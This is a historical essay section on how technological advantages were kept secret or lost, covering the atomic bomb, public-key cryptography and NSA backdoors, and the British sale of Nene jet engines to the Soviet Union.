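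Britain still had uranium ore to bargain with. Under a temporary deal it received half of the new ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the two governments agreed that the United States would get most of the ore. In return, Britain got information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson concedes that it was less than the British wanted.

The ban did not stop Britain, whose ministers had decided in January 1947 to develop a bomb although the country could hardly afford one. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, is remembered as saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant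 Britain, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July. The United States had little left to protect by refusing, since its ally already had the weapon. Britain later bought American Polaris missiles.

### What the spies took and what the Army published

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected that thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk. The report set out what they could discuss, so that he could prosecute anyone who went further. It was meant to leave out the most sensitive technical details, but one was included in the first printing by mistake. When the Army removed it from the next printing, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and, Ord writes, learned from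 the deletion that the detail was important.

Many Manhattan Project scientists thought secrecy was pointless. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, veterans of the project argued there was "no secret to be kept". In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish their findings, over the War Department's objections.

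The Soviet Union already had far more information than the report contained. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the same time American scientists were learning of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on detailed documents about the bomb itself, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, supplied more. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages. Most of the spies acted from conviction, and some were offended by offers of money. The Soviet Union was also an ally at the time, and the United States openly sent it industrial information and, on request, a little deliberately impure uranium.

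These spies had not been Groves's main concern. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), describes a security system designed largely to keep the project secret from Congress and the public, and to stop scientists from seeing the whole of it. Groves later testified that the system had concentrated on indiscretion more than disloyalty.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are educated guesses. Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet programme, thinks that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), is less sure that they saved any time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it spared them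 a great deal of uncertainty. On the higher estimates, perfect security would have made the American monopoly last six or seven years instead of four.

### Why the monopoly did not become permanent

To make its monopoly permanent, the United States had to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb or persuade it not to, and secrecy could do neither for long. The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's uranium, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. This hurt the Soviet programme, which was short of uranium until the Soviets found a stock in defeated Germany that saved about a year on their first plutonium reactor. But low-grade ore is common, so the shortage could not last.

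Attempts at international agreement also failed. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to try to avoid an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea, and in the Hyde Park paper he and Roosevelt ruled out any announcement to the world. After the war the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, doubts that the plan ever had much of a chance. He cites Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who later recalled that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up America's.

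Truman's administration also hoped to use the monopoly as leverage over Moscow. But only a severe threat could have made Stalin abandon a bomb programme he had given top priority, and the United States had few bombs at first. In late 1945 Oak Ridge was producing enough uranium for about one bomb every two months, though plutonium added to that. Washington also did not think time was short, because its intelligence agencies overestimated the American lead.

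Bohr's plan might have worked. Ord points out that it would have sacrificed little, because the Soviet Union was learning the secrets anyway, but he is unsure how much good it would have done. It seems clear that the United States could not have kept the bomb to itself merely by guarding its laboratories better, because the Soviet government had enough money, had good physicists and was determined to build one.

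### Why copying took so long

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi report that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the first American bomb. The Americans had made the original in slightly less time, even though the Soviets had a detailed description from Fuchs. Britain took longer still, although its programme employed scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Mackenzie and Spinardi conclude that the documents left out much of what the designers knew. The Americans had also underestimated how difficult the design would be. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

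These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war and Britain was nearly bankrupt. Both would have been slow even if their designers had known everything. A better comparison comes from inside the United States, where the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Livermore's designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed. One test left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore's deliberate choice of designs very different from those of Los Alamos could also explain these failures.

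The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, is evidence on the other side. Livermore hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about the skills needed to make the materials and build the weapon.

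Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. He adds that manufacturers gradually build such knowledge into equipment. For example, the standard method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Mackenzie and Spinardi claim little more than this about the spread of weapons, and accept that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. Their bolder claim is about disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends it from the designers to the whole system of materials, skills and institutions that a country would have to dismantle.

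### The technology comes within reach

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with civilian nuclear facilities, largely to win influence. It had just refused to share the military side of the technology with its closest ally. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to separate, because a country that can make reactor fuel has already done much of the work needed to make bomb material. According to Dennis, India and Israel both seem to have drawn on their civilian programmes to build weapons. Political scientists have since tested statistically whether nuclear assistance generally contributed to weapons programmes.

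Enriching uranium also became much cheaper. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. The main wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen people could run a small plant that used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two main kinds of uranium. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

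*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had built one with few people and little technology. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the remaining difficulty was running a research programme, at which Libya and possibly Iraq had failed.

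The industrial effort needed to build a bomb, which had protected the American lead in 1945, was therefore no longer much of an obstacle. Yet since 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have become nuclear powers, and South Africa has since dismantled its bombs.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under international inspection, and tightened their rules on other sensitive exports. Kemp argues that such controls would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he studied. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, draws a lesson more favourable to controls from the network of A.Q. Khan. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European company, and later sold the technology to Libya,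 Iran and North Korea.

The stolen plans slowed down the countries that received them, because they were incomplete and described a model that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design to pursue them and, by Kemp's estimate, took six years to get a working machine, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves. Libya and Iran had the same difficulties. Because all the customers needed to buy the same parts from abroad, intelligence agencies could follow the trade, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment bound for Libya.

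Kemp and Montgomery are largely describing different countries. Controls and surveillance can catch a state that has to buy its equipment, but they do little about Germany, Japan or Sweden, which can make their own. Export controls therefore cannot explain why the most capable countries stopped. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, LobeLog's review of Kemp's article, notes that American experts have argued about export controls since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to settle the matter.

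American protection explains more of those cases. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. A secret forecast that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Kennedy in 1963, described in Asterisk, allows a rough test. It named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American guarantees, and none of them built it. Of the five without guarantees, all but Sweden eventually built one. Britain also fits the pattern, since it decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. France is an exception, because it tested a bomb in 1960 despite being in NATO. Eight countries are also too few to rule out other causes, such as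 West Germany's and Japan's recent defeat in war.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came too late to explain the early restraint. Robichaud compares the treaty in its first years to "a white picket fence". France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and inspectors looked only at what governments declared, so Iraq could run a secret weapons programme as a member. Members may still enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and come very close to a bomb without breaking the rules. But the treaty did let countries reassure their neighbours, and it now has 191 signatories. Robichaud suspects that the norm it established, that respectable countries do without nuclear weapons, may matter more than guarantees, controls or sanctions.

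That leaves the possibility that most governments never wanted the bomb much. Kemp says that most capable countries seem content to know they could build one if they had to. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored the idea but lacked a strong enough reason to continue, though he warns that motivation is hard to study and that Sweden's programme was much more advanced than Japan's. Low motivation is also hard to separate from the other explanations. A security guarantee reduces a country's need for a bomb, and the threat of sanctions or an attack, such as Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, makes it riskier to pursue one.

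Weak demand, much of it the result of alliances, is still the best explanation for why countries that could have built the bomb by themselves did not. For poorer and less organised states, such as Libya, export controls and the difficulty of the work probably mattered more. Neither explanation depends much on the secrets that the United States tried to keep in 1945. The bomb also spread less because it is of little use to a country that feels safe. It earns no money, and a country without it does not fall behind its neighbours in making anything else.

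## Case history: cryptography

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is closer to pure ideas than almost any other technology. Anyone who understands a new cipher can use it with an ordinary computer, so a government can't keep it exclusive by guarding a material, as it can guard uranium to limit nuclear weapons. It must rely on secrecy or on laws against sharing.

### Public keys

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private one. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the public key to a padlock that the recipient leaves at every post office, which anyone can snap shut on a box but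 only the recipient can open. The method relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

### GCHQ's secret discovery

James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ that made codes for the British government. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage all the keys they needed, but Ellis, like everyone else, assumed that secret communication required a shared secret. His paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* credits a wartime Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. The report proposed a telephone on which the recipient added noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracted the noise at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, even though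 the two people had agreed on nothing beforehand. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could.

He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. It relied on look-up tables far too large to build, and he left the search for a practical method to better number theorists. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. In a small example, a recipient might choose the primes 3 and 11 and announce their product, 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The recipient uses the primes to work out the exponent that reverses this, which is 17. Raising 8 to the 17th power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number. An eavesdropper who could factor 33 could do the same, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

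Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each chooses a secret number, uses it in a calculation and sends the other the result. Both can then calculate the same key, but an eavesdropper who has seen both results cannot.

Researchers at Stanford and MIT reached all three results without knowing of GCHQ's work.

| Result | Written up at GCHQ | Published openly | Gap |
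|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

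The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson had the idea about two years before he wrote it up. The other gaps are arguably too long, because an outsider came up with the central idea in 1974, less than five years after Ellis. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a cruder scheme in which one person publishes a million small puzzles, each hiding a different key. The other person solves one at random and announces its serial number. An eavesdropper would have to solve about half a million puzzles to find the right one. Merkle's teacher was not interested and a journal initially rejected his paper, so it did not appear until 1978.

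### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ did very little with its discovery. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as the agency's director, said that the high cost of computing made early development difficult, and that the internet later made the technology essential. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says the agency was reportedly unsure whether the method was foolproof. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks GCHQ's mathematicians never understood the significance of what they had found, which included digital signatures, a way to prove who sent a message.

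These explanations are compatible. GCHQ wanted to make it easier to deliver keys to the armed forces, and a slow new method was only a modest improvement for an organisation with its own couriers. The people who most needed public keys were strangers who wanted to do business over a network, and there were hardly any in 1973. GCHQ had the invention but none of what Teece calls the complementary assets.

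It also could not easily acquire them while keeping the secret. Ellis explains that professional cryptographers work in closed communities because their methods are most valuable when adversaries know least about them, and that agencies release the history only when secrecy is no longer useful. Meanwhile, MIT patented RSA, the method of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and the three founded a company to sell it. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him "you did more with it than we did", but revealed nothing else. GCHQ began to publish its papers in December 1997, weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

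America's National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's counterpart, tried to slow the open researchers. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its conferences on cryptography might break arms export law. Hellman's university advised him to present his students' papers himself that October, since it could defend a professor more easily than a student. A few years later the NSA persuaded a panel of academics to recommend that researchers send the agency their papers for review before publication. The arrangement was voluntary, like the physicists' committee of 1940, but this time there was no war, and most cryptographers ignored it.

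### An attack kept secret for sixteen years

The NSA and IBM kept a different idea to themselves for much longer. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with advice from the NSA, which also pressed for a shorter key. The US government adopted DES in 1977, and banks and businesses then used it around the world. The full workings of DES were public, including the eight tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the data. But neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in these tables, and some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

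In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir published a new method of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They encrypted many pairs of messages that differed in a chosen way and studied how the coded versions differed. In a good cipher, every difference should be about equally likely. If some are more common, an attacker can use the pattern to narrow down the key. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. The attack broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key on versions with up to fifteen rounds.

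The real cipher had just one more round than that, which was suspicious. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith confirmed that he and his IBM colleagues had known of the attack and had designed the cipher from the start to resist it. An attacker would need the encrypted versions of more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text that he had chosen himself. IBM had agreed with the NSA to keep quiet, because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. IBM therefore kept the idea exclusive for the government while selling a product that used it.

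The secret lasted about sixteen years, more than twice as long as GCHQ's. Outsiders had less reason to look for it. Anyone building a computer network in the 1970s could see that delivering keys would be a problem, but few academics were trying to break ciphers like DES, and those who studied it found a design that already resisted the attack. Like Babbage's manufacturer with his rival's cloth, they could examine the product closely and still not learn the method. The attack was also valuable because it easily broke some ciphers whose designers did not know of it, such as the Japanese FEAL. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how often the agencies used it.

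### Selling a weakened product

The NSA helped strengthen DES without saying how, but it helped weaken the cipher machines of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold them to more than 120 governments over half a century. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on an internal CIA history showing that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The company sold secure machines to some friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. NSA cryptographers designed the rigged ciphers to look strong but be easy for American and German analysts to break.

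The agencies took a course between hoarding and selling. They kept the knowledge of how to make and break a strong cipher, sold a weaker one, and collected the profits. According to the history, Crypto AG accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s, although an agency's account of its own operation may exaggerate its success.

The scheme depended on buyers who could not judge a cipher for themselves. In Shepard's model, buyers who cannot check quality order less, but Crypto AG's customers apparently trusted Swiss neutrality. The Soviet Union and China, which had excellent cryptographers, never bought the machines. The company also had to deceive its own staff. In 1977 it dismissed an engineer who had fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested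 a Crypto AG salesman and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the scheme. This alarmed the Germans, who sold their share the next year, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Many governments went on buying the machines even after American journalists reported much of the story in 1995.

### Export controls, PGP and the Clipper chip

The United States also used the law to keep strong encryption from foreigners, licensing its export as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. In June 2026 it briefly required licences for foreign access to two AI models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The encryption controls caused little trouble while governments and banks were the main buyers, but by the early 1990s software companies wanted to put encryption into ordinary products.

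From 1992 a company could get quick approval to export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸. Netscape therefore made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days using idle computers at his institute. IBM's Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys abroad but gave the NSA 24 bits of each, which Lotus, unlike Crypto AG, disclosed to its customers. The agency then had only 40 bits left to guess.

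Meanwhile, strong encryption had already spread abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which used RSA to encrypt email. His friends posted it on the internet, and within days people in other countries had copies. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The law did not cover books, and in 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code (the program as its author writes it) as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned another printed version, page by page, to produce a legal copy.

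The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the government could still read. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could block the government's access and keep the strong encryption. But the chip was already failing, because foreigners had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap, and Americans could get the encryption program PGP for free. AT&T sold few of the telephones, and the government bought most of them.

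### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it, and so forced him to ask the government's permission to speak (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

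A federal judge agreed in 1996 that the licensing rules violated the constitutional right to free speech. In May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld the ruling two to one, but its reasoning covered only source code, which people write and read, and not the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. Mark and Scher stress that the case therefore set no binding precedent.

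Other courts disagreed with each other. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. In 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed his challenge to that refusal. In 2000 an appeals court in Ohio held, in a separate case, that source code was protected speech.

### What ended the controls

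In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of the controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. After a one-time review, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length to almost every country. Programmers could post source code on the internet if they told the government where it was.

The courts probably explain the second change. It came while the government faced a rehearing it might lose, and it gave Bernstein most of what he had asked for. But no court had ordered the government to lift its controls on commercial products, which most companies sold without source code.

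The internet alone cannot explain why the controls ended, because PGP leaked in 1991 and the controls lasted another nine years. The government could tolerate a leak as long as few people used the leaked program. PGP was awkward to use, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so limits on Netscape and Microsoft still kept most foreign communications weakly encrypted. This was a success for the NSA, and its effects outlasted the policy. As late as 2015, researchers could trick many websites into falling back on the old export keys.

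Those limits became more damaging in the late 1990s, because online shopping and banking needed strong encryption and customers abroad could buy it elsewhere. A 1999 count by George Washington University and Network Associates found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. Network Associates owned PGP and wanted the controls lifted, but the products it counted did exist. In 1996, an independent panel of the National Research Council had already recommended that the government loosen the controls, and some of its members had seen the secret evidence. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen them.

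The US government also tried to persuade other supplier countries to restrict exports. In December 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But within weeks France, until then one of the strictest countries in Europe, announced that its citizens could use 128-bit keys, and in June 1999 Germany endorsed strong encryption for everyone. Commercial demand and foreign supply together look like the main reason the United States relaxed its controls. American companies would have lobbied hard even without foreign rivals, but their strongest argument, that the controls cost them sales without denying anyone the technology, depended on those rivals. The internet contributed mostly by creating the demand.

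### What secrecy cost in trust

The NSA still wanted to read foreign messages, and by the mid-2000s it was again promoting a weak product under a trusted name. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA got into an official American standard. Encryption programs use such generators to make keys. Dual EC depended on two published constants, and anyone who knew a particular number linking them could predict its output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had planted the back door, and Reuters reported that it had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in RSA's software.

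A back door of this kind is easier to keep exclusive than an idea. Mathematicians in any country could reinvent public-key cryptography, but talent would not help them guess the number the NSA had picked, even if they noticed that such a number might exist.

The NSA lost credibility as a result. In December 1995 an American standards committee was hesitating over elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer and more efficient kind of public-key system. Koblitz and Menezes recount that the NSA's representative left to make a phone call, then returned and announced that the agency considered the system secure enough for the whole US government. The committee approved it. After 2013 some prominent cryptographers treated the NSA's enthusiasm for elliptic curves as a reason to avoid them altogether.

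They suspected a set of curves that the government had standardised in 2000 and that now protect much of the internet. The NSA had calculated each curve from a "seed", an apparently random number. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency never explained where the seeds came from. If the NSA had known of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried seed after seed until one produced such a curve. It could have ruled this out by taking the seeds from the digits of pi, as a German group did for its own curves in 2005. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, remembered only that he had scrambled a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He died in 2023, and nobody could find the sentence.

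In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its AI model Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not a sentence. The NSA had started the generator from the time on a computer's clock, on several days in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). He had offered a prize for the answer in 2023 because he thought the speculation was harming confidence in sound cryptography.

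The answer nearly rules out foul play. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first sixteen usable curves from each, it would have had only about a billion curves to pick from. The most worrying scenario that critics had proposed assumed a choice of about 10²¹. The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others.

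The harm is hard to measure. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that such doubts erode trust, but Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves even after the Snowden leaks. The main effect was that cryptographers worked on designing replacements for curves that had nothing wrong with them. The NSA could not have cleared itself even if it had wanted to, because its staff had forgotten the answer.

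### Publishing the attack and keeping the tool

AI models can now find new attacks on ciphers, so their developers must decide whether to publish them, as IBM and the NSA had to in 1974. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two such attacks in July. One roughly halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Anthropic published the HAWK method in full, with working code, but had not yet released Claude Mythos, the model that found the attacks, to the public, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026).

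Anthropic gave up little by publishing the attacks. Neither threatened a system in use, and the US government was still deciding whether to standardise HAWK, so a warning was more useful than secrecy. Deciding whether to publish would be harder for an attack on a cipher that banks already relied on, because publication would help thieves before the banks could change their systems.

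## Case history: jet engines

A jet engine is harder to copy than a cipher, because understanding how the engine works is only a small part of being able to build one. The idea was public from early on. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry saw little use for it and did not ask for secrecy, so the patent was published. In 1935 Whittle let it lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee.

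A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and forces the hot gas out of the back. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor. Whittle used a centrifugal compressor, in which a spinning disc flings the air outwards. Germany's wartime production engines used axial compressors, which push the air along a shaft through rows of small blades. Axial engines are slimmer and can be improved further, but they were harder to make.

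### Britain gives the engine to the United States

By 1941 the British government valued the engine enough to develop it in secret, but that year it shared the engine with the United States. General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army's air force, learned about it on a visit to England in April and asked for it. In October the British flew over an engine, drawings of a newer model and a few of Whittle's engineers. The Army passed everything to General Electric (GE), which already made turbochargers for aircraft and so knew how to build turbines that spin in hot exhaust gas. GE had its own version running by April 1942. A prototype American jet fighter flew that October, five months before the first British one.

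GE therefore received the engine, the drawings and the know-how together, and it already had relevant experience and factories. The gift made sense for Britain, which depended on American supplies and wanted jets built in quantity. But the government made the decision, and Whittle's small company lost control of its invention at home and abroad. In *World War to Cold War*, Nahum (2002) finds that strains between Whittle and the Ministry of Aircraft Production nearly ended the project.

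The United States soon caught up. In June 1944 Stanley Hooker, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, visited GE and found two types of engine running at 4,000 pounds of thrust, about twice as much as Rolls-Royce's Derwent. He went home determined to beat them, and Rolls-Royce designed and built a new engine, the Nene, in less than six months. On its first night of testing, in October 1944, it reached about 4,000 pounds. Overnight the staff fitted vanes to guide the air into the compressor, and the next morning the engine produced 5,000 pounds at the same temperature, more than any other jet engine in the world. The gift had let the United States overtake Britain in less than three years, but Rolls-Royce regained the lead within months by improving its own technology.

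### Licences for the Nene

The RAF was satisfied with its existing fighters and interested in axial engines for the next ones, so it had little use for the Nene. Rolls-Royce sold it abroad instead. Pratt & Whitney, the American company that had built many of the Allies' piston engines, ended the war without a jet engine of its own. It acquired a licence to make the Nene for the US Navy and built 1,139. Companies in France, Canada and Australia also made the engine under licence.

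This is what the theory of licensing predicts. Rolls-Royce could not easily have supplied the US Navy from Derby, since the Navy wanted its engines made in America and GE was already offering American jets. Refusing the licence would have lost Rolls-Royce the fees without protecting much. Still, the licence helped Pratt & Whitney, a strong competitor, enter the business, and in the 1950s its own engines powered the B-52 bomber and the first Boeing 707s. It is hard to tell how much of that Pratt & Whitney owed to the Nene, because a company with its money, staff and customers would probably have learned to make jets anyway.

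### The sale to the Soviet Union

After the war Soviet factories copied German jet engines, which wore out quickly. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy British Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. Toby Low, a junior minister, later described the British response to the Commons (Hansard, 1953). In July 1946 the Labour government classified the manufacturing rights for all jet engines as secret and so refused to sell them. For several months it also refused, on security grounds, to license the export of the engines themselves, but it gave way under Soviet pressure.

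The British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union ten Nene engines in September 1946 and another fifteen in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948). It also licensed the sale of 30 Derwents, for a total of 55 engines. George Strauss, the minister of supply, said all of them were exported during 1947, but Low dated the sales from December 1946 to January 1948. In March 1948 the government banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union.

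Rolls-Royce wanted to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, and the British government blocked the sale for a while before allowing it. According to Hansard for December 1948, the government said it changed its mind because refusing a licence would have gone against its general export policy. Britain badly needed exports and ministers still hoped for decent relations with Moscow, and they gave these aims more weight than the buyer's military gain.

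The Soviet Union put the engine into a new fighter, the MiG-15. Low told the Commons that a prototype with a Nene existed by July 1948, though aviation histories usually date its first flight to 30 December 1947. A prototype could fly with an imported engine, so a better measure of copying is when Soviet factories could make the engine themselves. Low said that by October 1949 they were producing an almost exact copy in quantity and the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons. That was less than three years after the first engines could have arrived.

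In 1951 Fitzroy Maclean, a Conservative MP, complained in Parliament that MiG-15s powered by copies of the Nene were being used against British troops in Korea (Hansard, 1951). Strauss replied that he did not know what the Soviets were doing with the engines. The US Navy's Panther fighters, which fought the MiGs there, used Pratt & Whitney's licensed version of the same engine.

### Was the know-how the real secret?

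Labour ministers had defended the sale by saying that the Nene was on the "open list". Low explained that this allowed a manufacturer to publish an engine's performance, but not to release its drawings or production data. Exporting the engine still required a separate licence, even though it was not secret.

George Wigg, a Labour MP, offered a better defence in the same debate. The engineers he had asked agreed that the real secret was the know-how, which the Soviets could not get even from the engine. Another Labour MP, Julian Snow, said the aircraft industry had told a parliamentary committee that the sale gave away no technical secrets. But the industry was hardly neutral, and the Soviet Union did copy the engine.

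Soviet engineers struggled to match the Nene's metals, but they had some help. Rolls-Royce had trained seventeen of them in Derby to maintain and repair the engines, so some know-how came with the product, and they had recent practice with the German designs. The Nene was also relatively easy to copy because it had a single compressor disc and one row of solid turbine blades. Its designers had gone from first drawings to a running engine in less than six months. The Soviets soon produced an enlarged version, the VK-1, with almost 6,000 pounds of thrust, and later let China build it too.

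Low's government estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines in 1946, and that its lead in this type had shrunk to three years or less by 1949. It blamed the sale for the loss of about two years. On that estimate, the Soviets gained about as much time by buying the engines at a commercial price as they are thought to have saved by stealing the design of the atomic bomb.

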